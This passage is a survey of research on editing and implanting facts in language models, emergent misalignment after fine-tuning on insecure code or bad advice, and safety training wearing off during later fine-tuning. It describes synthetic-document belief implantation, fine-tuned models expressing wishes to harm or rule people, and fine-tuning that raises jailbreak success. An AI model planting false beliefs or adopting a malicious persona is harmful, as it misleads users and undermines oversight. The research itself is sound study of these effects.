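Andy Clark replied that individual weights may mean nothing even though the patterns of activity they produce fall into orderly groups, such as one for mammals and one for fish. Paul Smolensky replied that a proposition can correspond to a region in the space of possible weight settings even if it corresponds to no single weight. On Daniel Dennett's account, a system believes something if assuming that it does reliably predicts its behavior, however the belief is stored.

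A network with two weights shows how Smolensky's reply can work. The output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The water rail's inputs are (1, 1) and the weka's are (1, −1). Training from zero on the water rail alone, with a target of 1, gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the weka, with a target of −1, moves them to 0 and 1. Neither weight stores the weka by itself, but the combined change, (−0.5, +0.5), is due to the weka alone. Subtracting it returns the weka's output to 0 and leaves the water rail's at 1. This works because the two inputs are at right angles. If they were not, removing one fact would disturb the other.

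Comparing two trained networks also gives weak evidence about how they store information, because in Speck and Shepard's experiment a row of random characters moved the final weights as far as a meaningful passage did.

Quine's holism concerns justification, or which beliefs the evidence supports, whereas Ramsey and colleagues' experiment concerns storage. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that experience tests beliefs together, not one at a time. Someone who believes that all rails fly, and then sees a weka run from a dog without taking off, can give up the rule, but can also conclude that the bird was injured or wasn't a rail. A person could keep every belief on a separate index card and still revise the cards this way, while a network can store everything in the same weights and adjust them without regard to which facts support which.

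### Writing one fact into a matrix

Language models store facts unevenly across their weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues showed this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They added noise to the internal activity for a subject's name until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity one position and layer at a time. Restoring it in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the name, made the right answer much more likely again.

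Finding the layers where restoring activity best recovers a fact localizes that fact only partly, because those layers also serve many other facts. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where restoring activity helps most is a poor guide to which layer a developer should edit. Even if one layer carries a fact while the model answers, changing another layer may also alter the answer.

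Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, treats one feed-forward matrix *W* as an associative memory of the kind in Kaplan and colleagues' account. Here the value linked to each key is what the layer adds to the model's calculation. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the subject's name through the model in several contexts and average the activity at its last token. This gives the key, k*.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer.
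3. Change the matrix so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys share. Any other key *k* receives a share of the change equal to k*ᵀC⁻¹k divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*.

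Suppose a key has two parts, one that all rails share and one for the weka alone, so the weka's key is (1, 1) and any other rail's is (1, 0). If *C* played no role, another rail would receive half of the change, as in the two-weight model with equally strong features. But if ordinary text uses the shared direction nine times as heavily as the weka's own, the other rail's share is (1/9)/(1/9 + 1), or one tenth. The method therefore stores the correction more completely as an exception when it protects other facts better.

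MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend ROME. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that the keys of protected facts hardly use. In the example, protecting the other rails would leave only the weka's own direction, so none of the correction would reach them. That is useful if the weka is the only exception, but it blocks any revision of the rule about island rails.

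### What an edit leaves behind

Ideally, an edit to one fact also changes the facts that follow from the new version and leaves all others unchanged. Cohen and colleagues' benchmark RippleEdits tests for both. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. The table shows these results as percentages and uses an invented edit, "Anna's brother is Ben", to explain the tests.

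| What should hold after the edit | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences: Ben's sister is Anna | 21 | 19 |
| Facts about the new answer: the job of Anna's brother is Ben's job | 48 | 26 |
| Chains leading to the subject: the brother of the founder of Anna's firm is Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Other names: the brother of Anna's pen name is Ben | 100 | 13 |
| Other answers: Anna's other brothers remain | 100 | 7 |
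| Other facts about the subject: Anna's birthplace is unchanged | 60 | 22 |

AlphaEdit reliably changes the answer when the subject goes by another name, but only a fifth of the logical consequences follow, and it gets four in ten of the other facts about the subject wrong. The zeros for chains are probably due to the edit's location. A question about the founder of a firm doesn't contain Anna's name, so the model may identify her only after the edited layer has run.

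These percentages are not a reliable ranking of methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores only edits that pass a first check, which between 18 and 99 of 100 edits did in its experiments. A method that fails on the hard edits can therefore face an easier test. Even on the edits that passed, the edited LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 models in that study were only 41 to 65 percent accurate on other facts about the subject.

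According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original RippleEdits study used about 5,000 edits, and editing the models' weights produced fewer than half of the expected changes. Putting the new fact in the model's input worked better. This suggests that the models could infer many of the consequences when the fact was in their input, but that editing the weights had not connected it to the rest of their knowledge.

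*ChainEdit* (2025) describes two findings about how editing one fact affects others. Unrelated facts are more likely to change if their internal representations resemble the edited fact's. Related facts are more likely to change consistently with the edit if their gradients resemble the edited fact's. Both findings fit the formula for a single training step, which has no term for whether one fact implies another. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise uses the entanglement of representations to predict an edit's ripple effects.

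A model can fail to learn even a direct implication of a fact when the question reverses the fact's order. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse. Models they fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" did not learn to answer with A when asked about B. GPT-4 could name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise in 79 percent of cases, but could name the celebrity from the mother in only 33 percent. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but does not directly make A more probable after B. ROME has the same asymmetry because it attaches a new value to the subject's key, and the reverse question begins with a different key.

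The small disturbances from repeated edits also add up, as they do when fine-tuning teaches a model many new facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that edited models gradually lost earlier facts and abilities, then collapsed. AlphaEdit's protection delays such damage, but each independent key it protects exactly leaves one fewer direction for edits. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, protecting 4,096 such keys would leave none.

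### Implanting a fact with documents

Training on many different consequences of a fact may better connect it to the model's other knowledge when an edit to one sentence stays isolated. *Believe It or Not* compares the two approaches on the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each of 24 false facts, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, ranging from news articles to textbooks, all set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web texts.

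They tested the depth of the resulting belief in three ways:

- *Generality*: does the model use the fact where nobody mentions it? A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- *Robustness*: does the answer survive a warning that the training was false, a request to find errors in a text that states the fact, and a four-turn debate against another model?
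- *Internal representation*: can a simple classifier, called a probe, tell the implanted statement from true ones by the model's internal activity?

Document training did well on the first two tests for most facts. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and giving it more rewordings of each fact did not consistently help. With the fact stated in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), the model answered indirect questions well but often abandoned the fact when challenged.

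More plausible false facts generally held up better. False reports of recent events and subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete absorbing methane to heal itself, mostly survived scrutiny. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were brittle. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model's probability of giving the false answer before this training explained about 60 percent of the variation across the 24 facts on most measures of success.

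Ordinary probes classified most implanted statements as true, but they did the same for facts from the system prompt, which the model gave up under pressure. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained stricter probes to separate them. These probes detected all the false facts except the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have responded to those words.

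To find out what made the documents effective, the team started with poor ones that contradicted the intended story, stated the fact vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising them to be consistent, or to state the fact clearly and directly, improved the results substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores.

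A plausible reason is the way gradients add up. Contradictory documents push the same answer in opposite directions, and most of the tokens in a vague document are about something else. A credible source can help a model choose between conflicting texts, as it did with the invented newspapers in *Formality is Favored*, but these documents all supported one side.

Variety had a different effect from clarity. With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. This matches the result from the model of the rails, where nine different birds changed the rule more than one bird repeated nine times.

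Document training adds many examples that show where a fact matters, which editing does not. The size of the weight change does not explain the difference between the two methods. Training only rank-1 LoRA adapters, the lowest rank possible, also implanted the facts once training ran for ten passes through the documents instead of one. A ROME edit also has rank 1, though it changes one matrix and the adapters can change many.

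### Related beliefs and extreme beliefs

A forum study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, measured the spread of three of these implanted facts in two smaller models, Llama-3 3B and 8B. It used a probe to estimate how true each model represented a statement as being, from 0 to 1. A statement counted as related if the false fact made it more likely without proving it. For the discovery of a dwarf planet, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table gives the average change.

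| False fact | 3B: fact itself | 3B: related | 8B: fact itself | 8B: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the 3B model, related statements always moved in the right direction, but so did some unrelated statements that should not have moved. In the 8B model, unrelated statements were more stable, but related statements moved clearly for only one fact. The model that stored the correction more selectively therefore also spread it less to related statements. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two models and 20 statements of each kind.

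Statements that the model initially rated near 0 or 1 moved most, usually towards the middle, so high confidence did not keep a belief stable. Random error in the probe could produce part of this pattern, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by milder ones. But the unrelated statements showed no such trend, so error probably doesn't explain all of it. Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the 8B model. Training on ordinary dialogue barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so false content is not the only cause.

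### From insecure code to general misconduct

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including wishes to harm or rule over people. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change.

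On eight questions that the team selected for interesting behaviour, 20 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, take the gap as a sign that the selection inflated the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model. The reward was a single number per answer and did not describe a malicious character, so the team suspects that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

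To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity. This second network breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active on the test questions after the bad fine-tuning, then added each one to the original model's activity or subtracted it from the misaligned models' activity.

The most powerful feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features related to sarcasm or joking bad advice. The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious one because this makes the code more probable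 and so lowers the loss. The strengthened character then also affects the model's answers to questions about money or politics.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

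Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 percent for insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5 percent, before the malicious answers appeared. These thresholds apply to these data sets and are not safe limits.

Reversing the effect took few examples. Wang and colleagues continued training the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5 percent were misaligned. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often, so this training may have suppressed the broader misalignment without removing the tendency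 to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

### Where the finding failed to replicate

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less consistent in other models. They trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds. Three other models met it with one seed. Larger models were generally more susceptible.

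Misalignment also appeared late in training. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with one seed, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 percent of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect comes from training past the point where the task is learned.

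Other results make a simple size threshold unlikely. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who reached 40 percent misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Different training data probably explains part of the disagreement, since Turner and colleagues used bad advice and Schreiber and Goldstein's main test used code.

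An apparently quick reversal of misalignment can depend on differences in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The experiment shows that tests of a repair need to control for features such as length, though it does not refute Wang and colleagues' result in GPT-4o.

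Researchers also dispute whether a persona is the right explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test questions were from the training data. They then fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights on various bad data sets. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. This figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions at the best-performing layer, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

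When the same team rewrote data sets in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into program code with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. They also tested whether different bad data sets produce the same internal change. In Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. The rate would not have risen if both data sets had turned on a single switch for an evil persona.

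In related work, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the more the internal activity for training and test questions overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted both. The two accounts can still be combined, since training may strengthen features that pretraining associated with bad characters, and questions close to the training data may activate those features most. Li and colleagues' results rule out a uniform change of character more clearly than they rule out persona features. A more direct test would be to subtract such a feature in their models and check whether the effect of distance disappears.

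### When spreading is wanted

The same mechanism produces generalization and damage. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious on other subjects, and training it on correct health advice made it harmless again on subjects the advice never mentioned. The spread is damage when it reaches cases that should not share the new answer, and the developer has to decide which cases those are, as with any rule revision.

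In the weka example, the test of rule revision already covers flightless island rails and rails that fly. A developer should add questions unrelated to birds and score the three groups separately, because a single "generalization" score would mix intended changes with damage. Tests of a model's conduct need the same division. A model trained to express uncertainty about drug doses should probably do so for other medical questions too, but it should not start expressing uncertainty about arithmetic.

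Reading the data beforehand is a poor substitute for such tests. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small data sets that look fairly ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained on a set of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly. Of the data sets, 72 percent had their side effect in all five other models that the team tried. In a separate study, 21 machine learning researchers named a real side effect in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. However, the effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the team repeated the training.

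Some damage is visible inside a model even when its answers look normal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, to their original versions by measuring internal activity on the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. The average difference revealed the training topic. After training on false baking facts, for instance, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Removing this constant bias made the models do worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data prevented most of the bias, but in some cases the models then learned the intended material less well.

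## Why corrections wear off, and how training can make them hold

Developers usually keep training a model after correcting it, for instance to teach it a new task. The later training can undo the correction even if none of its examples contradict it. This effect is easiest to measure in safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 3,000 random examples from a set of harmless instructions. On a standard test of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks then rose from 2.1 to 12.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 3.2 to 9.8 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

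### A pull towards earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuning moves a model away from what it learned in pretraining and further training lets it move back.

Ji and colleagues treat training as data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and a token with probability *p* then takes −log₂ *p* bits, so lowering the cross-entropy loss shortens the code. Their theorem concerns one model that compresses a large data set (pretraining), a small one (safety training) and a still smaller one (later fine-tuning). According to the theorem, if the large set is *k* times the size of the small one, adding fine-tuning data changes the compression of the small set about *k* times as fast as that of the large set. They compare this to two springs joined end to end,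 where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that the data sets have distinct and independent distributions, that a few replies make up most of each set, and that a larger model captures longer stretches of text exactly. Ji and colleagues consider the assumed distribution of replies the theory's main weakness.

Frequency matching gives the same ratio in a simpler case. Suppose 10,000 texts answer "yes", 100 answer "no", and a developer adds ten more that answer "yes". The loss on the "no" texts rises by 0.00099, while the loss on the "yes" texts falls by a hundredth of that. Both changes are tiny because the model trains on all the texts together. In a real relapse, the developer trains on the later data alone, so the earlier texts no longer produce gradients. The theorem covers only joint training, so it doesn't explain why a small fine-tuning set can do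 so much damage.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, in separate rounds. They split each of three data sets into thirds and saved the model after each third. They had the saved models answer new questions, then trained earlier and later models on each other's answers. Training later models on earlier models' answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.227 against 0.323, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This comparison doesn't rule out that the loss was lower simply because the earlier models' answers were more predictable.

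In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, such as safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the first behaviour scored higher on it at the start, but they lost it faster and ended up with lower scores. The team calls this rebound. It increased with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

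Larger models may simply learn faster from any new data, as Souly and colleagues suggested for poisoned documents. Training the same models on an unrelated task would show whether they return to old behaviour faster than they learn something new.

### Which examples cause the relapse

Bach and colleagues extended the idea of elasticity to single examples. They ranked 15,000 harmless instructions by the size of their gradients and trained models on different fifths of the set. They then measured how far each model's outputs were from those of the pretrained model and the safety-trained model, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more.

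| Model | Examples used | Attacks that succeed (%) | KL, pretrained model | KL, safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Middle gradients | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middle gradients | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

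Training on examples with large gradients left both models less safe and closer to their pretrained versions. This fits elasticity, but the evidence that these gradients point back towards the pretrained weights is weak. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine between the gradient and the direction back to the pretrained weights was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for mid-sized ones, even among the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most. There was no difference in the middle layers.

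The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification. A safety-trained model tends to write long replies, so a one-word target is improbable from the first token on. The prevalence of short answers among these examples also fits a different explanation of relapse.

### Training that changes only the first words

Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* using the gradients of a single training step.

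A model without safety training seldom begins its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot", so the residual on those words is large. But once the words are there, even this model tends to continue the refusal. Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some number of tokens, it gives every next token of the reply a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. Softmax probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely respond to a change in the scores. If the slopes of the scores with respect to the weights have a total size of at most *C*, those of the probabilities are below

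C × √(2ε)

With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.14 *C*. The first training step therefore mainly changes the opening. The later tokens remain almost as predictable as before, so the same argument applies to the next step and, if the learning rate is small enough, to any fixed number of steps.

Real replies are less predictable than the proof assumes. On 256 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave later tokens an average probability of around 0.5, so the residual there is still about half its maximum, and a reply has many more late tokens than early ones. The proof's conclusion may still hold for another reason. Many late tokens have several acceptable alternatives, and if the model already gives each wording a probability close to how often it appears in the refusals, the pushes on them cancel on average. They don't cancel at the opening, because the model gave more probability to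 a different kind of reply there.

If safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a model's replies, later training has little to reverse. Any data set whose replies go straight to the answer trains the model away from opening with "I cannot", and short answers do this most directly.

Neither paper tests its explanation against the other's, but the two explanations make different predictions. If Lyu and colleagues are right, a relapse should consist mostly of changes at the first tokens, whereas if elasticity is the cause, the whole reply should move back towards pretrained behaviour. Another test would be to train the model to return to a refusal after some harmful text, so that later tokens also have large residuals. Lyu and colleagues trained a model this way to resist attacks. If its refusals also lasted longer under harmless fine-tuning than those of a model with the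 same amount of ordinary safety training, that would favour their explanation.

The evidence is mixed. Rebound also occurred with film reviews, which don't open with a refusal, though their first words could still set the tone. Rebound was stronger after more pretraining, which favours elasticity, but more pretraining also makes continuations more predictable. Both mechanisms could operate at once. In the weka example, the answer is a single word, so the opening is the whole correction and the distinction disappears.

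### Changing the data

Most remedies for forgetting protect the answers a model gives before a round of training begins. If a developer uses these remedies while correcting the model, they protect its wrong answers too. To make a correction last, the developer has to use them in later training, after the model has learned the corrected answer.

Replay mixes old examples into the new data so that the old ones keep producing gradients. In the two-weight model with equal features, training on the weka alone lowers the output for flying rails from 1 to 0. With one flying rail example for each weka example, and small steps, this output falls only to about 0.45 before returning to 1. With one for every ten, it falls to 0.11 and takes about eight times as long to recover. The output returns to 1 in both cases because this model can fit both birds, so the share of replayed examples determines only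 how far the output falls and how long it takes to recover.

Replay takes extra computation and requires suitable old data, which outside developers often lack for a pretrained model. Replaying the correction during later training protects it, but replaying old texts that claim wekas fly would bring back the error.

In reinforcement learning, replay can solve a sampling problem. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses training towards a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour. In that setting, replay makes sure that the old behaviour appears in the batches and leaves the best solution unchanged. Without replay, if 2 percent of a model's samples show the old behaviour, a batch of 32 contains none of them about half the time (0.98 to the 32nd power is 0.52). A training step on such a batch works as if only the new behaviour mattered.

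A developer can also leave out the later examples most likely to cause relapse. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row, using only the 20 percent of each batch with mid-sized gradients. Attacks then succeeded 6.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent after ordinary training and 11.8 percent with random selection. The method requires extra gradient calculations and discards data. It is unsuitable for the correction itself, because a counterexample to a confident rule has a large gradient and would be among the first examples removed.

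Training on varied documents and different counterexamples helps a model apply a corrected fact or rule to new cases, but the model can also start using words from those texts where they don't belong, an effect called priming. Sun and colleagues reduced priming with "stepping-stone" texts, which lead up to a surprising word through intermediate ideas. For example, a text about the weka could first describe an island without mammals, then birds with small wings, and finally state that the weka cannot fly.

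The aim is to divide the surprise among several words. A word with a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2. Three words with a probability of 0.05 each have a combined loss of 9.0, which is almost as high. But priming appeared below a probability of about 0.001, and each of the three words is well above that.

Sun and colleagues used stepping stones to rewrite the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. Median priming fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still learned the original texts. Choosing the most extreme texts may have exaggerated the fall, since some would probably have caused less priming in a second run even without rewriting. But in PaLM 2, stepping stones also reduced priming more than simple rewrites or added logical consequences did, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the result.

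### Changing the gradient

Some methods leave the data alone and change the training step. Gradient episodic memory, or GEM, keeps a small store of old examples and checks whether the new gradient conflicts with theirs, meaning that the dot product is negative. If it does, GEM removes the conflicting part. With one old gradient, the new step uses

g' = g_new − (g_new · g_old / |g_old|²) g_old

The dot product of g' and g_old is zero, so a small step no longer changes the old loss. PCGrad, a method for training on several tasks at once, adjusts each task's gradient in the same way before adding the gradients together.

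In the two-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first weka step lowers the shared weight to 0.8 even with projection, because the flying rails' gradient is zero at the start. At the second step, the weka's gradient is (1.6, 1.6) and the flying rail's is (−0.2, 0). Projection removes the conflicting part of the weka's gradient, leaving (0, 1.6), which changes only the weka's own weight. Training ends with the weka at −1 and all other rails, including the takahē, at 0.8.

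Projection thus protects the water rail by storing the correction as an exception. To revise the rule for island rails, the developer would have to leave island rails out of the protected examples and add some as counterexamples. Projection requires an extra gradient calculation at each step.

Sun and colleagues found a cruder method by accident. The usual way to simplify an update is to keep only the largest changes in the weights. When they kept the largest 15 percent, the model still learned the text and still showed priming. When they instead discarded the largest 8 percent, a method they call ignore-k, median priming in PaLM 2 fell by 96 percent and the model learned the text about as well. Its predictions on Wikipedia did not get worse. Results were similar for Gemma-2B and Llama-7B. Discarding only 4 percent helped little.

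Sun and colleagues do not know why this works. The largest changes may occur in weights that many texts share. In the two-weight model with a strong shared feature, discarding the larger change would leave the whole correction in the weka's own weight. If the weka's own feature were stronger, discarding the larger change would instead leave the correction in the shared weight, where it would affect every rail. Ignore-k may also keep a correction from spreading where it should, such as to the takahē, but the experiments measured only unwanted spread.

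### Protecting the weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change weights that matter for old answers. It adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) × sum of F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the old value of weight *i*, F_i estimates its importance from the squared slopes of the model's log-probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the weight shared by all rails is nine times as important as the weka's own, a light penalty leaves the shared weight with one tenth of the correction. The other rails again end at 0.8.

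EWC works less well in a language model. In the experiment on new facts about places and artworks, Kaplan and colleagues compared it with a plain penalty on distance from the old weights, with low-rank updates (LoRA) and with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The models got 78 to 84 percent of the other known facts right, little better than the 78 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Standard EWC uses examples from the old task to estimate how important each weight is. Here the old task was pretraining, so the team had to use a sample of known facts.

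In a test with 10,000 invented places that had name-like labels, penalizing the model for moving away from its old weights still left a loss of about 10 points on old facts. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting only by preventing the model from learning the new facts.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a related weakness in a small image network, where several measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, even when they weighted changes by importance. The network could forget a lot after a small change to its weights, and a large change could do no harm.

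Freezing some of the weights is more effective, but mainly because it stops the model from learning new facts. This is true beyond the attention-only training described earlier. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24.2 percent of the new facts and kept 88.3 percent accuracy on old ones. When they trained only another part, it learned 8.6 percent and kept 91.8 percent. Accuracy on old facts fell as the model learned more new ones, largely regardless of which weights they trained. Freezing therefore suits later training that should not change corrected facts.

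### Protecting the outputs

Self-distillation penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. The developer saves a copy of the model, called the teacher, and adds a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The student is the model in training, and the divergence compares its probabilities with the teacher's for each token in the current batch. Kaplan and colleagues first trained for one pass on known facts so that the teacher had learned the question format. They set λ to 1.

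Accuracy on other known facts then fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the share of new facts the model learned was at most 1.5 points lower. Models with 7 and 8 billion weights gave similar results. The benefit was larger for facts that the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, knew only under some prompts. Accuracy on these fell from 64 to 43 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but to 58 percent with self-distillation.

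Even with the penalty, the model can partly learn a new answer. Suppose the teacher gives "no" a probability of 0.05 for the weka. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of 0.525, halfway between the teacher's 0.05 and the example's target of 1. "No" is then barely the most likely answer. Kaplan and colleagues also sharpened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which would raise the 0.525 to about 0.63. A test that counts only the most likely answer would show a complete correction, but the model would be far less certain than after ordinary training.

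Kaplan and colleagues attribute self-distillation's advantage over weight penalties to the way new facts interfere with old ones, which is by raising the scores of wrong answers. Self-distillation penalizes changes in the model's outputs, so it limits this interference directly. A penalty on the size of weight changes restrains the changes that cause interference no more than any others. In support of this explanation, self-distillation held the drift in internal activity for real places to about 5 percent instead of 11 percent.

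The team also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often a judge model preferred its replies in a standard comparison, and how far accuracy on old facts was below the highest value in any run.

| Training | Replies preferred (%) | Fall in factual accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 1.7 |
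| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 0.9 |

These results are the best evidence here that an earlier correction can be protected during later training. They are weaker evidence about making the correction in the first place, because Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts it did not know rather than replacing confident errors. A teacher that predicts every rail flies would preserve that wrong rule. One way around this is a method the team cites, in which the teacher is the same model with a demonstration of the right behaviour in its input.

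### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy reinforcement learning can limit the change in a model's outputs without penalizing that change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both methods reached the same performance on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can.

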